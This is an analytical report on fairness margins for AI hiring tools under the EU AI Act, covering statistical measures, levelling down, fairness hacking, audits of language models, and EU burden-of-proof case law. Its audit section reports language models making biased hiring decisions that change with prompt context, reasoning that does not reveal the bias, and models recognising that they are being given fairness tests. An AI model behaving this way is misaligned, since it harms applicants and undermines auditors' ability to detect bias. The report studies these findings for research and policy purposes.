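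A bigger limitation is that Bell and colleagues' optimisation program used the actual outcomes, such as who had passed the examination or repaid the loan, to choose whom to select. A provider has to choose without that information. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that suitable models exist and leave open how to find one. They also found that there are fewer options when the groups are narrower, such as black women instead of all women, because base rates then tend to differ more.

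Later work mostly supports the general point. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) also argues for accepting small disparities on several measures instead of demanding none on one. Smola and Smola derive the best available trade-off between approximate fairness and predictive power. They find that the further apart base rates are, the more fairness a provider must give up to keep the same predictive power. A uniform tolerance would therefore be easy to meet in some occupations but require a large loss of predictive power in others.

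*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) instead corrects the training data first, so that they describe an imagined fair world with equal base rates. The measures no longer conflict in that world, but the actual applicants come from the real one. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Sariola and colleagues tried something similar by resampling hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from audit studies, a separate check on how employers treat different groups, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

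### The 2023 experiment

The researchers who suggested the margin had met the problem in their own work. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues trained classifiers to satisfy demographic parity and then checked what happened to conditional demographic disparity. They used three datasets, all American and all common in fairness research:

| Dataset | People | What the model predicts | Explanatory factor |
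|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7,214 defendants | Rearrest within two years | Number of previous convictions |
| Adult | 48,842 people in census data | Income above $50,000 | Education |
| Law | 124,557 law school applicants | Admission | University grades |

They looked at sex and race separately in each dataset, and reduced race to two categories. Men were the better-off group in Adult and Law, but women were better off in COMPAS, where they were less likely to be rearrested.

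Their training method, which Celis and colleagues had developed, looks for the most accurate model that meets a fairness constraint:

$$\text{maximise accuracy} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\text{lower favourable-outcome rate}}{\text{higher favourable-outcome rate}} \geq \tau$$

The researchers set $\tau$ before training, from 0, which applies no constraint, to 1, where the method aims for equal rates. They trained models at values across this range, held back 30% of the data for testing, and averaged the results of ten rounds. They then picked the $\tau$ that seemed to offer the best compromise between fairness and accuracy: 0.9 for COMPAS, 0.6 for sex and 0.7 for race in Adult, and 0.7 for sex and 0.6 for race in Law.

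The table gives their results for the actual outcomes in the test data, for a model with no constraint, and for the model they preferred. They expressed both measures as ratios, so 1 means no gap. For conditional demographic disparity, they divided the smaller of the two shares by the larger and took a weighted average across the levels of the explanatory factor.

| | Parity ratio: actual | No constraint | Preferred | Conditional measure: actual | No constraint | Preferred |
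|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Adult, sex | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Adult, race | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Law, sex | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Law, race | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The COMPAS result by sex is the hardest to reconcile with a margin. The constraint raised the parity ratio from 0.79 to 0.82, a change small enough that it might be due to chance, while the conditional measure fell from 0.83 to 0.58. Under a minimum ratio of 0.80, the original model would fail and the constrained one would pass, even though the constrained model treated men and women with similar criminal records less equally. The same happened by race, where the ratio rose from 0.72 to 0.82 and the conditional measure fell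 from 0.71 to 0.57.

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues explain the drop for sex in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage they suggest that the constraint forced equal rates where a difference in previous convictions justified unequal ones, which could amount to reverse discrimination. In another they treat the 0.58 as evidence of unethical discrimination in the system. The measure can't show which explanation is right, because dividing the smaller share by the larger hides which group has the smaller share. Anyone applying a legal margin based on such a ratio would also need to record the direction of the gap.

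In Adult and in Law by race, the constraint raised both measures, often by a lot. Yet the preferred models for Adult reached only 0.73, and the one for Law by race reached 0.79, so all three would fail a limit of 0.80. The other three would pass. If the limit applied to the conditional measure instead, only the model for Law by sex would pass, with 0.82.

A provider could respond by raising $\tau$, but the Adult models had already lost a lot of accuracy. They were 80% accurate without a constraint and fluctuated between 60% and 70% as it tightened, which is less than the 76% achieved by predicting a low income for everyone. In COMPAS, the stricter constraint for sex lowered accuracy by only two points, from 66% to 64%. In Law by sex, where the original ratio was 0.96, adding a constraint made both measures worse, so a provider that applies a correction as a precaution can create a gap where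 there was almost none.

Setting $\tau$ at the legal minimum also does not guarantee compliance. The COMPAS models trained with $\tau$ at 0.9 reached only 0.82 on the test data, while the Law model for race trained with $\tau$ at 0.6 reached 0.79. A provider would have to measure the fairness of the finished model rather than rely on the setting used in training.

These figures depend on a value of $\tau$ that the researchers say they chose arbitrarily. Their choice of explanatory factors was also arbitrary, because they had no access to legal or subject experts. Each analysis used a single factor, and a different one could produce quite different conditional results. The researchers note that grades may reflect past inequality, and the same could be true of previous convictions if the police patrol some districts more than others. The paper's text and table also differ slightly. For example,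 the text gives the preferred COMPAS model for sex a ratio of 0.81 instead of 0.82, and puts the highest conditional result for Adult at 0.58 instead of 0.62. None of these differences would move a model across the 0.80 line.

The experiment shows, on real data, that a model can improve on the measure in the law while getting worse on another that a court might care about more. It can't show what the right margin would be, and none of the three datasets concerns hiring. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes similar conflicts and recommends reporting several measures side by side, because a single one can hide the trade-off. A law could follow this advice by setting a limit for one measure and requiring providers to publish the others.

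### Levelling down

Every measure that compares two groups also allows levelling down, which means closing a gap by treating the better-off group worse. The hiring tool that selected 200 fewer men reached a perfect ratio of 1.00 this way, but doing so meant rejecting 160 suitable men.

Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. The developers can reduce the gap by flagging more black patients as high-risk, though this leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, flagging more of them would make the program too inaccurate. If the miss rates still differ, the developers can make them equal by relabelling some white patients from high-risk to low-risk. This improves the fairness measure, but more cancers go undetected and black patients gain nothing.

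This can happen without any developer intending it. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups but doesn't specify the rate, so a tool that selects everyone satisfies it, as does a tool that selects no one. Developers usually settle the rate by choosing the most accurate model that meets the constraint. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least where the model was least confident, and both groups contain such cases. The training method therefore turns some doubtful rejections in the worse-off group into selections, and some doubtful selections in the better-off group into rejections. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for well-calibrated models, this combination preserves the most accuracy.

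To see how often fairness methods narrow a gap by making results worse for some people, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples of two widely used free toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn, they allowed the models to become more complex and then enforced each of the three fairness measures it offered. Each time, the toolkit narrowed the gap partly by improving results for the worse-off group and partly by worsening results for the other. The example they tested from IBM's toolkit did the same. They also cite a study of image recognition by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods made miss rates more equal by raising the average miss rate for every group.

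These demonstrations use standard datasets and don't establish how often commercial providers level down. That would be hard to find out because fairness reports usually give only the difference or ratio between groups. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues used the same kind of method and reported their results this way too. Their table shows that the ratio for sex in the Adult dataset rose from 0.47 to 0.73, but not whether the model predicted high incomes for more women or for fewer men.

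Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such measures as a warning that something may be wrong, but they object to using them to decide which model to deploy, since a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it. A legal margin would give every provider a strong reason to aim for it. This is a more serious problem for the 2023 suggestion than the incompatibility theorems, because a tolerance eases those conflicts but does not discourage levelling down.

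They propose a minimum for each group instead of a limit on the gap between groups. A rule might require a screening program to detect at least 90% of cancers in every group. Making results worse for white patients would then not help the developer comply. On the Adult data, they raised the rate of favourable predictions for women to the level of men's without lowering the men's rate. This version was less accurate than one that met demographic parity in the usual way, so levelling up can reduce accuracy, but it does not by default make results worse for the better-off group.

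A minimum rate suits cancer screening better than hiring. There is no cap on how many cancers a program may detect, but employers usually have a limited number of jobs to fill. An employer with ten vacancies and 1,500 applicants could not hire 25% of any large group, however fair its tool was. Legislators could set a minimum detection rate for medical systems, but they would probably have to keep a comparison between groups for hiring.

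A ban on levelling down could accompany that comparison, but its effect would depend on the number of places. If the law required a ratio of 0.90, the tool that selects 300 of 1,000 men and 120 of 500 women would fall short. If the tool only draws up a list for interviews, the employer could meet the ratio by adding 15 women, without removing any men. If there are exactly 420 places, the provider would have to move 11 of them from men to women. The men's rate would then fall, but Mittelstadt and colleagues would not count this as levelling down, because the women's gain depends on it. To tell these cases apart, an authority would need the number of places and both groups' selection rates before and after the correction.

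## Whether compliance with a margin can be measured

Even if legislators chose the selection-rate ratio and set the minimum for hiring tools at 0.80, an honest tester could still measure the ratio wrongly. A test covers only a limited number of applicants, and the tester often does not know which groups they belong to.

### Sampling error

A tool that selects 25% of men and 25% of women in the long run can still fail its provider's test, because the numbers selected vary from one sample to the next. If the provider tests it on 100 men and 100 women and it happens to select 26 men and 19 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.73, and the tool fails.

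To find out how often this happens, let $M$ and $W$ be the numbers of men and women selected. Women fall below the limit whenever $W - 0.8M$ is negative. With $n$ people in each group and a true selection rate of $p$, this quantity has

$$\text{mean} = 0.2\,np \qquad\qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{np(1-p)(1+0.8^2)}$$

With 100 people per group, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 5.5, so zero lies 0.90 standard deviations below the mean. A normal distribution has about 18% of its area below that point, and adding up the exact binomial probabilities also gives 18%. With 1,000 people per group, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 17.5, so zero lies 2.85 standard deviations below the mean and the chance of a result below zero falls to 0.2%.

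| People per group | True rate, men | True rate, women | True ratio | Chance that women fall below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 25% | 1.00 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 1.00 | 13% |
| 100 | 25% | 17.5% | 0.70 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 17.5% | 0.70 | 94% |

The tool can also fail because men's selection rate falls below 0.80 of women's. When the true rates are equal, this doubles the chance of failure, to about 36% with 100 people per group and 0.4% with 1,000. The third row shows that the ratio can be unreliable even with many applicants if the tool selects few of them. A tool that picks 5% of 1,000 people in each group selects only about 50 from each, so a few decisions can change the ratio substantially. Tools that should fail can also pass when samples are small. With 100 people per group, a tool with a true ratio of 0.70 passes almost a third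 of the time.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If a tester repeated the test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. The screening tool that selects 300 of 1,000 men and 120 of 500 women has a measured ratio of 0.80. A common approximation for its interval is

$$0.80 \times e^{\pm 1.96\,s} \qquad\text{with}\qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1-0.24}{120} + \frac{1-0.30}{300}} \approx 0.093$$

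which gives a range from 0.67 to 0.96. Even with 1,500 applicants, the provider can't tell whether the true ratio is comfortably above the limit or well below it.

A significance test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal. For this tool the probability is about 1.5%, which is below the customary 5%, so the gap is statistically significant. That is good evidence that the tool selects men and women at different rates, but it doesn't show whether the true ratio is 0.75 or 0.85.

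A law with a margin would therefore have to decide whether providers or applicants bear the risk of an uncertain result. If a tool failed only when its whole interval lay below 0.80, small tests would strongly favour the provider. For example, a tool that selected 25 of 100 men would fail only if it selected 10 or fewer of 100 women. Requiring the whole interval to lie above 0.80 would make small tests favour the applicants. At a selection rate of 25%, a provider would then need about 460 people in each group to pass, even if the measured ratio were exactly 1.00. Comparing only the measured ratio with 0.80 is simpler, but much of the result would then depend on chance.

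### Small and intersecting groups

The uncertainty is greatest for the groups that may most need protection. Suppose 50 of the 500 female applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and the tool selects 12 of them. Their selection rate is 24%, so the ratio of their rate to the men's is again 0.80, but the interval runs from 0.48 to 1.32. Selecting one more of them would raise the ratio to 0.87, and selecting one fewer would lower it to 0.73. If five of these women are disabled, selecting one of the five gives a ratio of 0.67 and selecting two gives 1.33, with no possible value in between.

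Leaving such groups out would make the test more reliable but could hide large gaps. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports that the language model GPT-4o scored men and women almost equally, with a ratio near 1.00. But when the testers combined race and gender, every language model in the study had at least one group with a ratio below 0.80. Match Score, a dedicated hiring model, stayed at 0.906 (±0.070) or higher.

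It is also unclear which combinations of characteristics the law would require a provider to test. Meding notes that the European Court of Justice has not settled whether discrimination at the intersection of two, such as age and gender, is a distinct form of discrimination.

### Access to data on ethnicity and disability

Employers often know applicants' sex and age, but many European employers and providers hold no data on ethnicity or disability. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin and health, which covers disability, but not sex or age, so a margin would be much easier to apply to sex and age.

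Article 10(5) of the Act as adopted in 2024 kept the proposal's exception for providers who need sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's 2026 amendment moved this exception to a new Article 4a, with six conditions. The provider must be unable to detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must limit re-use of the sensitive data and apply up-to-date security measures such as pseudonymisation. It must control and document access, and may not share the data with other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed the data.

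The recitals call bias detection a matter of substantial public interest, which is one of the GDPR's grounds for an exception. They also say the permission should apply early enough for providers to prepare for the high-risk requirements.

The amendment extended the exception to deployers, and to providers of AI systems and models that are not high-risk, under the same conditions. In January 2026, according to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping such processing strictly necessary, clearly limited and subject to strong safeguards. Article 4a keeps the strict necessity test and states that the extension creates no obligation to look for bias, so an employer that buys a hiring tool may check it for bias by ethnic origin but doesn't have to.

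Even with permission to process data on ethnic origin, an employer would normally have to ask applicants for it, and some would refuse. If those who expect discrimination refuse more often, the ratio will be based on data that underrepresents them. The conditions attached to the permission also make evidence harder to share and preserve. The employer could not simply pass the individual records to the provider. It could send totals, such as 12 selected out of 50, but totals for very small groups may identify people. A rejected applicant who sued a few years later might find that the employer had already deleted the individual records.

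### Fairness hacking

A provider could also exploit uncertain results by repeating a test and putting only a pass in its file. If it tested a tool with a true ratio of 0.70 on five fresh samples, each of 100 men and 100 women, the tool would have a better than 80% chance of passing at least once.

In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) compare such practices with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. They distinguish between searching for a convenient metric and searching for convenient groups within one metric. To demonstrate the second, they simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and an algorithm that was right 75% of the time, whatever attributes a person had. The algorithm had no built-in bias, but by chance its error rates differed between people with and without some of the attributes. Someone could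 therefore make it look biased or fair by choosing which attributes to report.

They then trained a real model on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US dataset, to predict how much people use health care. For race, eight of 12 metrics indicated a bias against black people and four indicated a bias against white people. A law that named the metric would still leave providers free to choose the groups and the sample unless it specified those too.

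Researchers usually guard against chance findings by requiring stronger evidence when they make more comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 134 attributes to compare, Meding and Hagendorff divided it by 134, which made the confidence intervals about 1.8 times as wide. The 8.4-point gap between racial groups in the rate of positive predictions remained significant, but a 12.1-point gap in miss rates did not.

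A provider could therefore hide a serious gap by adding dozens of irrelevant attributes to its test, because the correction could widen the intervals so much that the gap no longer counted as significant. The law would need to fix the list of groups in advance to prevent this.

The demonstrations show that fairness hacking is possible, but not how often companies do it. It can also happen by accident. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses its title as the term for a related problem. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem as arriving at a test that suggests low bias but does not predict how the system behaves in use. It cites earlier research in which a model's measured fairness changed with how developers split the data into training and test sets, or even with the order of the training data. A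 developer that trains 20 versions and keeps the one with the best ratio has probably kept one whose ratio was partly luck, and should expect a lower ratio on new applicants.

### Why a provider's result may not hold for an employer

A tool's ratio depends on the people it assesses. In the provider's test, 70% of the men and 52% of the women have degrees, and the tool that selects 40% of graduates and 1 in 15 other applicants has a ratio of 0.80. At an employer where 70% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants have degrees, the same tool selects 30% of the men and 18% of the women, and the ratio is 0.61. At an employer where equal shares of men and women have degrees, the ratio is 1.00.

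The number of vacancies also affects the ratio of women's selection rate to men's. Suppose a tool's scores are normally distributed for each sex, and women score a fifth of a standard deviation lower on average. An employer that interviews the top half of the men, and every woman above the same cut-off, will get a ratio of 0.84. If it raises the cut-off so that only the top 10% of men pass, the ratio drops to 0.69. So even if the provider passed its test honestly, an employer could fall below 0.80 just by being more selective.

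*The Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* similarly notes that firms often design an algorithm before they have information about the people it will assess, so better results on a fixed dataset may not carry over to a new population. More encouragingly, it also reports that search strategies that need few resources can reliably find less discriminatory models whose results do carry over.

The Act defines testing data as data for confirming a system's expected performance before it goes on the market, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers must also monitor their systems after the sale, but they would depend on employers for the figures they need.

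### Audits of language models in hiring

Auditors can avoid relying on missing data by using fictitious applicants. They give the tool pairs of applications that are identical except for the names, which suggest different sexes or ethnic origins, and count how often the decisions within a pair differ.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 language models and about 6,000 real US job advertisements. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants, one with a typically black name and one with a typically white name, and decided whether to offer each applicant a telephone interview. Thirteen of the models also judged pairs that differed by sex. The ratios in the table are approximate because they come from the reported gaps and the rounded average callback rates.

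| Model | Comparison | Average callback rate | Gap | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | Race | 91% | 2.12 points in favour of white names | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | Race | 42% | 3.01 points in favour of black names | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Race | 78% | 0.14 points, not significant | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | Sex | 25% | 5.80 points in favour of women | 0.79 |

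Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, significantly favoured white names. The later models favoured black names or showed no significant gap, so a result from one version of a model does not reliably predict the result for the next.

Only one of the 27 comparisons by race or sex, Claude 3 Haiku's result for men, falls below 0.80, but most of the gaps are statistically significant. With this many pairs, even a gap of 0.67 points is significant.

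It isn't obvious that a margin should tolerate the smaller gaps. In pairs of applicants with identical qualifications, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white-named applicant 953 times and only the black-named applicant 443 times. That looks much more like direct discrimination than a gap caused by different qualifications, and a ratio of 0.98 would hide it. A ratio among real applicants and a comparison of identical applications measure different things, so a provider could pass either test while failing the other.

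Gao and colleagues used the same short prompt throughout. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested prompts more like a real employer's. They told the models not to discriminate, and in a simple test the gaps were close to zero. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of black and female candidates. For Mistral Small, the gap between black and white candidates grew from 2 points to 11. With an average interview rate of 50%, an 11-point gap means the lower rate divided by the higher is about 0.80. With an average of 25%, it is 0.64.

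The changes were hard to predict. With a description of Meta as the employer, three leading commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, and came back when the employer was also very selective. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have revealed the gaps. An employer could therefore change the ratio of a tool it had bought by pasting in its own company description. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by editing how the models represent race and gender internally, but an employer usually has no access to a commercial model's internals.

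A more recent audit found much less bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after correction. In the rankings, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic trait did, though the data were insufficient to show that it helped more.

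Rewording the instructions made no difference either. An apparent reversal of the result for black names disappeared once Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the two groups having received different applications. Their prompts were minimal, so the result doesn't contradict what Karvonen and Marks found with company descriptions. But it suggests that changing the wording matters less than changing the situation the prompt describes.

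Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models recognise obvious tests. When the four candidates were identical except for their names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so recognition may not explain the ties. Still, an authority that relied on comparing identical applications would learn very little about how a model ranks real candidates.

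A name is also only one way to signal a group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Tonneau and colleagues compared different signals for the same group, using more than 14.8 million prompts, and found that both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the signal. A tool that passes a test with names could still show bias when the signal is a dialect or the name of a university.

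### What a prescribed test could solve

Supporters of a margin can reply that the AI Act could prescribe the test along with the limit, as New York City's audit law already does in part. The Act could name the groups, set a minimum number of selected people, and specify how to treat an interval that includes 0.80. It could also require providers to register each test before running it and report every result.

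This would deal with most deliberate fairness hacking. Meding and Hagendorff recommend much the same, including registration in advance, confidence intervals and a written reason for the choice of metric. They also want testers to consider whether a gap is large enough to matter, and a margin sets that threshold. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, propose multiverse analysis, in which the tester evaluates a model under many reasonable combinations of choices instead of one. For language models, Vohra and Ravikiran want audits to use several question formats and to include an artificial bias of known size to check that the test can detect it.

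A prescribed test would also make sampling error manageable for large groups, because everyone would know in advance how much data a provider needs and which side an inconclusive result counts against. Zollo and colleagues agree that current rules lack clear metrics and testing protocols, but argue that testing methods for generative AI have to improve before legislators can write good rules. Existing tests usually cover a single question and answer under fixed settings, while real users hold long conversations and change the settings.

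Missing data is harder to fix this way. The law could require employers to ask about ethnic origin and disability, which Article 4a does not do, but it could not make applicants answer truthfully. For small groups, a provider could pool results from many customers. Twenty employers with 50 minority women each would provide data on 1,000 women, enough for a useful estimate, although the average could be good even if one employer had a ratio of 0.50.

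To find that employer, someone would have to repeat the test there. A large employer could do this every year, but an employer with 40 male and 40 female applicants a year would need more than 11 years to reach 460 of each, and by then it would probably have replaced the tool.

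## What legal effect a margin could have under EU equality law

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues suggested a margin that would create a presumption in the defendant's favour if a tool is inside it and against the defendant if it is outside. EU equality law already regulates who has to prove what, and it leaves much more room for a presumption against the employer than for one in the employer's favour.

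### The burden of proof

Three directives cover most disputes about hiring tools. Directive 2000/43 deals with race and ethnic origin, Directive 2000/78 with religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work, and Directive 2006/54 with sex at work. Their rules on proof (Articles 8, 10 and 19 respectively) are practically the same.

Under Article 8 of *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), the claimant first has to establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred, which lawyers call a prima facie case. If the claimant does this, the burden of proof shifts to the respondent, usually the employer, who has to prove that there was no discrimination, for example by justifying the criterion that caused the gap.

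National courts decide which facts are enough to shift the burden of proof, and the directive's recitals mention statistics as one way to show indirect discrimination. A ratio of 0.75 could therefore shift the burden even without a margin in the AI Act. Mittelstadt tells equality bodies that statistics can have this effect, but warns that courts don't accept every kind of statistical evidence.

The most useful precedent for opaque software is probably the Danfoss case of 1989. The Danish company Danfoss paid its staff individual supplements based on factors including mobility, training and seniority, but an employee could not find out why her pay differed from that of a man doing the same work. *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*, a case summary from the Czech government's office (Úřad vlády ČR), reports that the union representing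 two female employees could show only that men in their wage groups earned more on average.

The European Court of Justice ruled that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows, for a relatively large number of employees, that women earn less on average than men, the employer has to prove that it does not discriminate. The Court reasoned that requiring more evidence from her would deprive her of effective legal protection. The ruling requires a large enough group but sets no minimum pay gap.

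The Court also distinguished two meanings of "mobility". If it meant willingness to work at varying hours and places, the employer could justify it by showing that this mattered for the employee's specific tasks. If it meant the quality of the work, the employer could not justify a result that systematically disadvantaged women, because the Court found it inconceivable that women's work should generally be worse. An employer whose software gives women lower scores for "quality" could face the same objection. However, Danfoss concerned colleagues in the same wage groups, whereas job applicants can have very different qualifications, so a gap in selection rates is weaker evidence of discrimination than a gap in pay for the same work.

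A rejected applicant may not have an average to cite. Galina Meister, a Russian systems engineer born in 1961, applied twice to the German company Speech Design for a job as an experienced software developer. The company rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. She suspected that it had discriminated against her because of her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person it had hired.

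The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-415/10 Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012) held that EU law did not entitle Meister, a rejected job applicant, to know whether the employer had hired someone else. But a national court could treat an employer's refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. It could also consider that Speech Design did not dispute Meister's expertise yet never interviewed her. The National Law Review reported that the German Federal Labour Court then dismissed her claim because the refusal alone did not establish a presumption of discrimination.

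The AI Act gives applicants somewhat more information. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on the output of most Annex III systems can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In a student thesis, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) doubts that this explanation will be enough to establish a prima facie case. The deployer may not understand the provider's software, the Act does not specify how detailed the explanation must be, and individuals have no right to the technical documentation. An explanation of one rejection also wouldn't normally include the ratio.

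### A safe harbour for tools inside the margin

A safe harbour is a rule that protects anyone who meets a stated condition, in this case a ratio of at least 0.80. Its effect would depend on whether the claimant could still shift the burden of proof to the employer. In a mild version, a ratio of 0.85 would not count as a fact suggesting discrimination, but the claimant could use other evidence, such as a recruiter's remark, to shift the burden as usual. In a strict version, the burden would never shift, so the claimant would have to prove the whole case, including matters that only the employer or the provider knows.

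Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues write that proving discrimination would be "the duty of the plaintiff", which sounds like the strict version, though they don't discuss the directives' two steps. Even the mild version would change the law, because under Danfoss a modest gap in an opaque system can shift the burden of proof, and under Seymour-Smith a small but persistent gap can be evidence of discrimination.

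A member state could not introduce the strict version by itself, because Article 6 of Directive 2000/43 makes the directive a minimum and Article 8(2) allows different national rules of evidence only if they are more favourable to claimants. The EU legislature could write into the AI Act that Article 8 of the directive works differently for tools inside the margin, because a regulation and a directive have the same rank and a later law can change an earlier one. But the provision would have to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks with the treaties. Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination, and Article 23 requires equality between women and men in all areas.

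The Court has struck down an exemption in EU equality legislation on these grounds before. Directive 2004/113 banned insurers from charging men and women different premiums because of their sex, but Article 5(2) let member states keep an exemption. According to FRA's summary of the case, the exemption applied only if relevant and accurate actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer organisation and two individuals challenged the national law that used the exemption.

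In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012, because it had no time limit and so worked against the equal treatment that the directive was supposed to achieve. The European Women's Lobby quotes the Court's more general principle that EU action on equality must contribute to its objective "in a coherent manner".

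A strict safe harbour might fail for the same reason. The AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights, and a fairness rule that left some victims of discrimination with less protection than before would be hard to reconcile with that aim. The insurance exemption failed despite good statistics, so measuring the ratio carefully might not be enough to keep the safe harbour valid.

But Test-Achats leaves open whether a safe harbour would be lawful. The insurance exemption let companies treat men and women differently, whereas a safe harbour would keep the prohibition and change only how claimants prove a breach. The legislature could also give it an expiry date, exclude direct discrimination, or let a judge disregard it when other evidence was strong. Each limit would make the safe harbour easier to defend in court but less useful to employers. It might survive a challenge with these limits, but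 probably not without them.

### A presumption against tools outside the margin

The other half of the suggestion, that a ratio below 0.80 should automatically shift the burden of proof, fits existing law much better. It would make the first step easier for claimants, which Article 8(2) allows member states to do. A national parliament could probably adopt such a rule for discrimination cases without a change to the AI Act.

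Case law also supports shifting the burden of proof when a gap has no obvious discriminatory cause. *Discrimination*, a British case summary, describes a speech therapist whose profession was mostly female and earned less than comparable professions with more men. Her employer replied that each profession had bargained for its pay separately and without sex bias. The Court held that the burden shifts once the claimant shows a prima facie case. Similarly, an employer might have to explain a ratio of 0.75 even if every step in developing the tool looked proper.

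The employer would need a chance to rebut the presumption, because the directive's definition of indirect discrimination excludes criteria that an employer can objectively justify. The law should also require a minimum number of applicants, as Danfoss did in general terms, so that a gap due to chance would rarely shift the burden of proof.

A presumption of discrimination that applies only to tools outside the margin would give developers less certainty than the 2023 suggestion was meant to provide. They would know that a ratio of 0.75 shifts the burden of proof, but they could not rely on a ratio of 0.85 to protect them.

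It would also give employers a reason to withhold unfavourable figures. An employer with a ratio of 0.85 would readily show it to the court, but one with a ratio of 0.75 could refuse, as Speech Design did, and hope that the claimant had no other evidence. The legislature could address this by letting a court presume that an employer who refuses to disclose the ratio is outside the margin.

The European Commission proposed something similar in 2022 for claims over damage caused by AI. Its proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, unless it proved otherwise. In some cases the court would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output or its failure to produce any output. For high-risk systems,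 the defendant could have avoided this second presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove causation.

The proposal contained no fairness margin and would not have replaced the burden-of-proof rules in equality law. Its presumptions would have helped only claimants, and defendants could have rebutted them. Deman reports that the Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", so even a modest change to the burden of proof for AI proved hard to pass.

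### Compliance with the AI Act and with equality law

If the AI Act set a minimum ratio without mentioning the burden of proof, a tool's compliance with the Act would not decide a discrimination case, because the two laws apply different tests to different parties. Under the Act, a market surveillance authority checks whether the provider tested, documented and designed the product properly, and can order changes or a withdrawal. A court hearing a discrimination case decides whether the employer put the applicant at an unjustified disadvantage, and can award compensation. Mittelstadt points out that deployers have their own duties under non-discrimination law, so the employer can't simply refer the applicant to the provider.

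An employer could lose a case over a tool that met every requirement of the Act. For example, the tool might have a ratio of 0.85 but penalise career breaks for no good reason. A provider could also break the Act by failing to keep test records, even if its tool discriminates against nobody. Deman concludes that the Act can reduce the technical biases that lead to discrimination, but leaves the legal assessment to equality law.

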